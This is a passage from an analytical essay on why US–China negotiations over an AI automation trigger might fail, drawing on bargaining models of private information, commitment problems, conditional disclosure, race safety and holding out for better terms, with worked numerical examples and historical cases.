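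A trigger based on training compute resembles the ban on production, because large data centres are few and visible. A trigger based on automated research is closer to the ban on weapons work, because inspectors would have to see how a laboratory does its research, which is what its rivals most want to know. This conflict between inspection and secrecy should be worse for closed states, where inspectors learn more that isn't already public. That suggests China has more to lose from inspections than the United States, although American companies may have more valuable methods to protect.

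Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after 1991 because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared German rearmament. The great powers did agree to limit large warships, which spies could count without inspections. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor by itself.

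The arms races in these periods account for almost 40 per cent of all military spending over the past two centuries. That makes the cases important, but it doesn't show how much of the spending this problem caused, because pride, domestic politics and a real wish for superiority were also present. New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* summarises a 2026 book in which Vaynman gives politics a larger role and argues that uncertainty from leadership changes or social unrest can make agreements possible.

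Inspectors could reveal less if they reported only whether a state had crossed the trigger. A machine that both sides had built and examined could read a laboratory's records and output a single yes or no. But A would have to trust that the records were complete, and checking this would again reveal more than whether the state had crossed the trigger.

### Disclosure in return for a commitment

If B fears that A will exploit what it learns, B could agree to disclose only if A first committed not to exploit the information. DiGiovanni and Clifton work out how much such conditional disclosure could achieve. In their model, each player hands its decisions to a device, such as a computer program, that can read the other players' devices before it acts. The device determines what its owner will do and whether to reveal its owner's type.

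In the simplest version, every device follows the same rule. If all the other devices match it, it reveals its owner's type and carries out the agreed action. If one doesn't, it punishes that device's owner and reveals nothing to them, so a player that departs from the agreement learns nothing it could exploit. In the example of the hidden weak point, the strong country would let inspectors in only if its rival's device ruled out the surprise attack.

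The result is a folk theorem, a proof that a very wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. Any achievable outcome, including any fully efficient one, can be an equilibrium if it gives each type of player at least what it could expect when the others punish it. Without verifiable disclosure, the outcome would also have to be incentive compatible.

Without that condition, the talks succeed in the earlier example where both states had secrets. There, a weak state could raise its average from 0.35 to 0.65 by claiming to be strong. Conditional disclosure prevents false claims. A weak state can still refuse to disclose, but then the other state races and the weak state expects only 0.25, so both types disclose.

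Requiring devices to match exactly is fragile, since two programs could behave the same way and still differ in a line of code. DiGiovanni and Clifton also describe a program that checks what the others would do instead of how they are written. To avoid an endless loop of programs simulating each other, it has a small probability ε of cooperating without checking. A player can exploit this by departing from the agreement, but if the largest possible payoff is 1 and ε is 1 per cent, the gain is at most about 0.02.

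The model's assumptions are very strong. The players must be able to bind themselves to a device, and each must be sure that the program it reads really controls the other's behaviour. They also need a shared source of random numbers. Reading a program might also reveal its owner's secrets, so DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that copies of AI agents could inspect one another inside a sealed system that deletes its contents if anyone tries to leak them. They acknowledge that neither human institutions nor current AI systems have the abilities the model requires.

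For triggers, the hardest assumption to satisfy may be that every type can prove exactly what it is. A state at 20 per cent automation would have to prove that it isn't at 60, and a promise from A not to exploit the evidence wouldn't help a state that has none. Conditional disclosure addresses the danger of revealing too much, so it would help most when a state has good proof but is afraid to show it.

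### Whether openness makes a race safer

Even if states could prove everything, it is not obvious that they should. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race for a powerful and dangerous technology. It compares the risk of disaster when states know no one's capability, only their own, or everyone's.

Two states each have a capability x, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum. Each chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance in the race is x − s. The winner uses the technology, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that harms both states equally. Winning safely is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and losing to a rival that avoids disaster is worth 1 − η. The parameter η, called enmity, measures how much a state minds losing.

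The better performer is more likely to win, but by how much depends on the race's decisiveness, m. A state with performance k₁ beats one with performance k₂ with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)).

A performance lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning if decisiveness (m) is 1, 65 per cent if m is 6, and 88 per cent if m is 20. When m is low, luck matters so much that cutting corners helps little, so risk generally rises with m.

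Openness can reduce competition or intensify it, depending on how close the states are. They compete less when they discover they are far apart, because the leader has room to be careful and the follower has little hope of catching up, but they cut corners to get ahead when they discover they are level. The table illustrates both effects with the model's formulas for a race that the better performer always wins, with enmity at 0.9.

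| Capabilities of the two states | Risk of disaster, each knows only its own | Risk of disaster, both are public |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 0.95 | 47% | 94% |
| 1.0 and 0.1 | 47% | 0% |

With private information, the leader takes the same risk in both rows because it doesn't know how close its rival is.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that, averaged over all possible capabilities, public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive. In their main simulation, with enmity at 0.9, public information becomes more dangerous once decisiveness (m) passes 6. As decisiveness falls below 6, evenly matched states that can see each other's capabilities quickly become more careful, while states without that information respond more slowly. The race is always at least as safe when neither state knows even its own capability as when each knows its own, because a state that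 doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting corners would help.

Four historical cases illustrate the results. The American missile build-up shows the danger of secrecy when the gap is large, since Khrushchev's boasts led the United States to believe it was behind when it was far ahead. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the example of a large gap that everyone can see, in which most states decide not to race. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 revealed a small gap and set off the space race, and the first American satellite followed four months later. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret by 1990 without provoking a race. Each case has other possible explanations, and South Africa had no close competitor whose reaction could test the theory.

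The model has no agreements, and its states can neither choose what to disclose nor spy on each other. Emery-Xu and colleagues name both as subjects for later work. They also doubt that bargaining over shares describes such races well, because a new technology may shift power suddenly and enormously. Their results are therefore most useful here for describing what the states would face if talks failed.

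They conclude that openness helps early in a technology's development, when progress is uncertain, and that secrecy may be safer near the end, when a small lead decides the outcome. Under a late trigger, inspectors would arrive at about that point. If they found that the United States and China were level, each country might cut corners to finish first.

However, a more dangerous race also makes an agreement more valuable. If the news doubled each state's racing cost, the range of triggers acceptable to two equal states would become twice as wide. The discovery could therefore help ongoing talks, but make the race worse if talks had already failed. Governments could reduce the danger by agreeing, before any inspector reports back, on the terms that would apply if the two sides turned out to be equal.

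## Obstacles that better information would not remove

Suppose inspectors had left A and B with no private information. Each would know how much of the other's research is automated, how fast that share is rising, and how much the other fears a race. In most of the earlier examples, they would then find the bargaining range and settle. If private information is blocking an agreement, talks should get easier as the two sides learn about each other.

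In the 1930s, Britain became readier to fight Germany as it learned more about what Hitler wanted. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, describes how Britain, at first unsure of his aims, made larger and larger concessions in the hope of satisfying him. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, British leaders became more confident that they faced a state they were unwilling to satisfy. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the East, "I don't see any way of accommodating him".

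The standard models of private information can't produce this result. In those models, a state that knows the least its rival will accept always prefers to concede it, however much that is, because a deal avoids the losses of a war. Long civil wars are also hard to explain by private information. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, and by then each side usually had a good idea of what the other could do.

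### Promises that a rising state would break

The main alternative explanation is the commitment problem. A state that is about to become stronger would like to promise not to exploit its strength, and its rival would like to accept. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both know nothing will hold the rising state to that promise once power has shifted, so the declining state may prefer to fight while it still can.

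Suppose A and B are equally strong and both know it. A's laboratories are about to hand most of their research to AI, and within a year B's expected share in a contest will fall from 0.5 to 0.2. The whole advantage is worth 1 a year, permanently, and each year counts 5 per cent less than the one before, so it is worth 20 today. B can still force a contest now, while the two are equal, by starting a crash programme and sabotaging A's data centres. A contest destroys a fifth of the advantage's value, so B expects 0.5 × 0.8 × 20 = 8 from it.

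To dissuade B, A can offer it all of this year's advantage, worth 1. From next year, however, A could get 0.8 × 0.8 × 20 = 12.8 from a contest, and it won't accept less, even if it has signed an agreement to do so. That leaves 7.2 for B, worth 6.84 today. A's best credible offer is therefore 7.84, and B does better by acting at once, even though the contest destroys 4 that the two could have shared.

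In general, let T be the total value, D what the declining state can get from a contest now, R what the rising state could get from one next year, and δ the value of next year relative to this one. Talks fail if

D > T − δR.

The right-hand side is the most that a deal today can give the declining state. Here it is 20 − 0.95 × 12.8 = 7.84, which is less than D = 8. Powell writes an equivalent condition that compares the size of the shift with what the two states save by not fighting.

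The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. If the same shift took three years, A could give B all of the advantage for three years instead of one, and its best offer would rise to about 9. A more destructive contest also makes agreement easier. If it destroyed 30 per cent of everything, B would expect only 7 from acting now, and A could credibly offer over 9.

The example depends on B having a useful option today that it won't have next year. In a war, that option is to attack. An ordinary race may offer no such option, because A's lead keeps growing whether or not B races. If B couldn't stop the shift, it would gain little by refusing A's terms. The commitment problem therefore explains sabotage and preventive war better than it explains why two governments let their laboratories continue their work.

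Powell finds the same mechanism in other situations, such as when striking first gives a large advantage. A state that stops to negotiate then gives its rival the chance to strike first. When fighting would destroy a fifth of the value, no division between two equal states will keep both from attacking if striking first raises a state's chance of winning above 62.5 per cent.

Concessions, most obviously chip exports, can also shift power. In an earlier model of Fearon's that Powell discusses, states avoid war when each small concession changes the balance only slightly. In Powell's version, a single concession is sure to cause a war only if it raises the rival's chance of winning by a large amount, which is at least 25 percentage points when fighting destroys a fifth of the value at stake. So shipping chips in small batches would be safer than opening the market all at once.

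Powell also thinks that indivisible stakes, one of Fearon's three explanations for war, are really a commitment problem. Two states could always avoid the damage of a war by tossing a coin for the prize, weighted to match their odds of winning, but the loser might then refuse to hand it over. The earlier suggestion of a coin toss between two triggers has the same problem.

Leaders may be unable to rely on promises at home either. In Powell's model of two equal states, a president who would be more likely to stay in office after winning a contest than after signing a deal may reject every deal the rival would accept. Suppose the president has an even chance of staying in office after a deal, and whichever party is out of office gets a fifth of what the country gains. If a contest would destroy a fifth of the value at stake, the president would reject all those deals only if victory raised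 the chance of staying in office above 92 per cent. If the contest would destroy a tenth, the threshold would be 69 per cent.

Finally, a state may find it too expensive to guard a settlement forever. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might force the United States to consider starting a war at the best moment. In the AI example, a contest destroys 4 out of 20, equivalent to 0.2 a year. If the two states together spend more than 0.2 a year on spies, standby data centres and other precautions against a treaty's collapse, the treaty saves them nothing.

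### Whether a trigger can stop the shift

So far, the two states have bargained over an advantage while power shifted by itself, but states can also bargain over power. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) proves that in a two-period model, states that can negotiate over their future strength never go to war, however large or rapid the shift would otherwise have been. The rising state gives up some of its future capability now, so it doesn't have to promise to be generous later. The Soviet Union did something like this when it removed its missiles from Cuba. Chadefaux also mentions the French prime minister's order on 30 July 1914 to pull troops back ten kilometres from the German border, though war followed within days.

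An automation trigger is a bargain of this kind. If A and B agree to a joint freeze while they are level, A's research never takes off, and B has no reason to act first.

Under a late trigger, A's duties start after power has shifted, when it could get 12.8 by breaking the treaty. B would then be relying on the same promise it couldn't trust before. Anyone proposing a late trigger therefore has to offer some security for that promise, and the power shift problem in *Demonstrating Restraint* explains why penalties that look large today may not provide it. An early trigger depends less on A's future goodwill, but it requires A to give up more of its lead.

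Chadefaux's proof also relies on assumptions that fit AI badly. In the basic model, weapons are useful only for fighting, so a state that gives them up loses only military power. Automated research would give a country medicines and profits as well as power. Bargaining over power can fail, too, if one state cares more about the future than the other, or if there are more than two states. A freeze between the United States and China might leave both worried about a third country that had not signed.

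### Delaney's argument and the replies

Oscar Delaney thinks that private information and commitment problems both apply to AI, but that commitment is the more serious problem. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, he accepts that governments can't tell from satellite images which algorithms a data centre is running. But a few spies in the leading project would give a rival decent knowledge of its capabilities and plans, whereas they couldn't make a promise binding.

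Like *Demonstrating Restraint*, Delaney argues that a country with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore the usual penalties for breaking a treaty. Other countries might welcome its superintelligence if the country could guarantee that it would share the wealth and leave them alone. Because it can't guarantee this, they may prefer to attack before it gains the advantage. Delaney suggests better lie detection, so that leaders could show that they intend to keep a treaty, and AI systems that refuse to help their own government dominate other countries. But lie detection would reveal only leaders' present intentions, which might change once their country had the advantage.

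The main objection is that the shift may be much smaller than Delaney expects. Delaney puts the chance that the only country with superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage at more than 50 per cent. One reader who had investigated the question put it below 10 per cent. Another expected superintelligence to look mostly like a harmless commercial product, with military uses that grew slowly and alarmed nobody.

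These figures make a large difference in the example. Suppose a decisive advantage for A would leave B with nothing, and otherwise the two would stay level. The talks then fail only if B puts the chance of this at about 58 per cent or more. Delaney's estimate could be above or below that threshold, while the reader's is far below it.

Fearon's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues gives reasons to doubt that a nuclear-armed B could ever be left with nothing. To disarm a well-prepared rival, an attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and bombers at the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. Even a perfect missile shield wouldn't stop a bomb already smuggled into a city. Fearon does think AI could help a state seize marginal territory, and that countries racing to restore their deterrents would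 create new dangers.

Fearon's argument seems strong on invasion, but it doesn't fully answer Delaney, because governments act on what they believe. In the same collection, Karl Mueller points out that a state may attack because it fears a disarming strike that is technically impossible. Better information could then prevent a war that seemed to result from a commitment problem. The useful information would be about what AI can't do, which a leader would find hard to prove.

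*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026) finds that cooperation can fail even when neither side has private information. Its simplest model is a Prisoner's Dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation brings the most growth, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. Repeating the game, or adding powerful new weapons and pre-emptive strikes, makes matters worse. Adding shared dangers, such as misuse and loss of control, can make cooperation possible. The result follows largely from the payoffs Root chooses, and a Prisoner's Dilemma leaves out the terms of cooperation, which trigger negotiators would spend most of their time on.

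### Why a lasting agreement can take longer to reach

In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) argues that states must always bargain over which of many possible agreements to adopt before they face the problem of enforcing it against cheating. Their expectations about enforcement affect the bargaining, sometimes unhelpfully.

States that care about the future are more likely to keep an agreement, because cheating brings a quick gain but a long punishment. Quick detection also helps. But if both sides expect an agreement to last, they may bargain harder before signing it, because its terms will matter for longer. Patient states also mind delay less, which makes it easier for them to hold out for better terms.

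Fearon models this as a war of attrition. There are two possible deals, each state prefers a different one, and both lose something every year until one gives in. Let g be the yearly difference between the two deals for each state, w the total that the two states lose each year by waiting instead of accepting the worse deal, and r the rate at which they discount the future. If neither gives in at once, the expected delay is

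g / (r × w).

Suppose A and B are level and must choose between a trigger that gives B 0.45 and one that gives it 0.55. At a racing cost of 0.1, each expects 0.4 a year without a deal. Each would gain 0.05 by accepting the trigger that is worse for it, so w is 0.1, and g is also 0.1. The table gives the expected delay in years.

| Yearly discount rate | Racing cost of 0.1 each | Racing cost of 0.2 each |
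|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 6.7 |
| 20% | 5 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.7 |

Both states know everything in this example, and the two triggers are not far apart. They might still wait for years, because a state that wins the argument collects 0.1 a year indefinitely. Fearon finds similar delays when each state alone knows how much it loses by waiting. Holding out then also signals that a state loses little by waiting, since the state that loses least can wait longest.

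The figures indicate the direction of the effect and shouldn't be read as forecasts. Some equilibria of the same model have shorter delays, and states can usually propose a compromise between the two deals. Standard bargaining models predict immediate agreement when states have complete information and can make any offer. With private information, those models can predict either a quick deal or a long standoff. So even here, better information could help if the negotiators were free to compromise.

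A two-year trigger, with a new negotiation afterwards, would be easier to sign than one meant to govern AI for decades, because the two sides would have less to fight over. But it would also give each side an earlier chance to use what it had learned about the other. This ratchet effect makes states reluctant to reveal anything.

Deadlines can help too, if nobody can move them. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, which ended in 1967, deadlines set by the negotiators achieved little, and the key concessions came just before the negotiating authority Congress had given the president expired. Advancing automation creates deadlines of this kind, since states can't choose a trigger that a laboratory has already passed. But a state that prefers a late trigger gains from letting such a deadline pass.

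### When both sides have seen the same evidence

Two governments could also fail to agree because they interpret the same facts differently. They could read each other's laboratory records and still expect different outcomes.

Even when A knows everything B knows, A may think B is weak while B thinks itself strong. There may then be no trigger that both will accept, just as if B were hiding its strength. Opening B's laboratories won't help, because A has already seen them. B's confidence would give A a reason to reconsider if B might have secrets, but here A will conclude that B is wrong.

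In 2004, Alastair Smith and Allan Stam built a model of war based on disagreements of this kind, in which fighting gradually brings the two sides' beliefs together. A serious AI accident might do the same for governments that disagree about danger, though they could then argue about what caused the accident.

Disagreement about the danger of a race is a smaller obstacle to a deal than disagreement about who would win. Some trigger is still acceptable to both states as long as the harms they each expect to suffer from racing add up to more than zero, though the state that fears the race less gets better terms.

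Agreement becomes harder when A and B disagree about which level of automation is dangerous. If B thinks the danger begins at 40 per cent and A thinks it begins at 80, a trigger at 70 would come too late to be much use to B. A trigger at 35 would make A give up years of progress for what it regards as no benefit. Each might then prefer no agreement to the other's proposal, even though both want to avoid a catastrophe.

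Experts already disagree about whether a faster AI race would be safer, even though they are not hiding anything from each other. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that a faster and more open race could be safer, because states are most likely to miscalculate during the long period of uncertainty before advanced AI arrives. Miles Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because it makes companies and countries cut corners.

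Fearon lists scientific disagreement about a policy's effects as a separate obstacle to cooperation. He adds that growing scientific consensus can show governments that they have something to gain, citing the 1979 convention on cross-border air pollution and the Montreal Protocol. For AI, joint experiments on how research behaves at different levels of automation would probably reduce such disagreement more than inspections would, because they could produce evidence that neither side has yet.

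### Secrecy about a shift in power

Several of these obstacles would probably occur together, and removing one can make another worse. Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe have studied a similar combination in nuclear proliferation, where one state is developing a bomb and its rival has only imperfect signs of the first state's progress.

Suppose A's research might take off within a year. If it does, B is left with nothing, and if it doesn't, the two stay level. A knows whether the chance of a take-off is 10 per cent or 90 per cent. B thinks these are equally likely, so it puts the chance at 50 per cent. The table uses the same figures as before, with acting now worth 8 to B.

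| What B believes about the chance of a take-off | The most a deal can give B | What B does |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.6 | Accepts a deal |
| 50% | 8.6 | Accepts a deal |
| 90% | 5.6 | Acts at once |

A deal is possible while B is uncertain about a take-off. Opening A's laboratories to inspectors would make the deal easier if they reported that a take-off was unlikely. But if they accurately reported that it was very likely, B would do better by sabotaging A's data centres than by making a deal, so the inspection would cause a conflict.

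A can foresee this, so if its research is close to taking off, it has a strong reason to deny it and to keep inspectors out. The commitment problem thus creates some of the secrecy that an observer might blame for the failure of the talks. Inspections can also help an attacker, as Coe and Vaynman point out, which gives A another reason to refuse them.

The order of negotiations also matters. A and B could sign a joint freeze while the chance still looks like one half, and admit inspectors only after A has stopped the research that might take off. An alarming report would then be less likely to start a conflict, because A would no longer be about to gain power. If the inspectors came first, B might have to choose between acting and trusting a promise.

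### How to tell the explanations apart

Failed negotiations look much the same from outside whatever their cause, since each side says the other's terms are unreasonable. Observers can learn more about the cause from how the states respond to new evidence or to a change in the form of an offer.

| Main obstacle | After the states share verified data | A change that should help |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | Demands move closer together | Inspections or a mediator |
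| Commitment problem | Talks may stall or get worse | Payment in advance, or a freeze before power shifts |
| Holding out for better terms | Positions change little until a deadline | A shorter agreement |
| Open disagreement | Both accept the data but forecast different results | Joint experiments |

The simplest test of whether private information made talks fail is when they failed, before or after the two sides exchanged data. If they failed before the exchange and recovered once each side had checked the other's claims, private information was probably the cause. The dispute over the Threshold Test Ban Treaty partly fits this pattern, because the joint measurements of 1988 came before the new protocol, but US-Soviet relations were improving too. States also tend to share data when they already expect to agree, so a deal that follows an exchange doesn't prove that the data produced it.

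A state's demands are another clue. A state that suspects a bluff wants records and tests, while one that fears a broken promise asks for deposits, control over chips or the right to respond quickly, and may keep asking after it has seen all the evidence. It could be pretending, since distrust is a convenient excuse for holding out. A negotiator could check by offering the same total value with more of it delivered up front. In the earlier example, if a third party could guarantee A's later payments, B would accept the offer it had refused, unless it was only holding out, in which case it would still demand more.

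Each government's private assessments would help distinguish bluffing from disagreement. If Chinese analysts told their own leaders what Chinese diplomats told Washington, and American analysts with the same data disagreed, neither side would be bluffing. Governments usually keep these assessments secret for decades, but spies and defectors sometimes reveal them earlier.

The absence of talks is also evidence of an enforcement problem. Fearon expects states that think an agreement would be unenforceable to avoid serious bargaining. They may discuss how to monitor one another, sign something vague or not negotiate at all. The negotiations that do take place are therefore a biased sample, which makes cheating look like a smaller problem than it is. The broad statements from the 2026 US–China summits fit this description, but governments that had only just started to talk could produce similar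 ones. If the US and China agree on how to measure automated research but still won't discuss a level at which to stop, lack of information will be a less plausible explanation.
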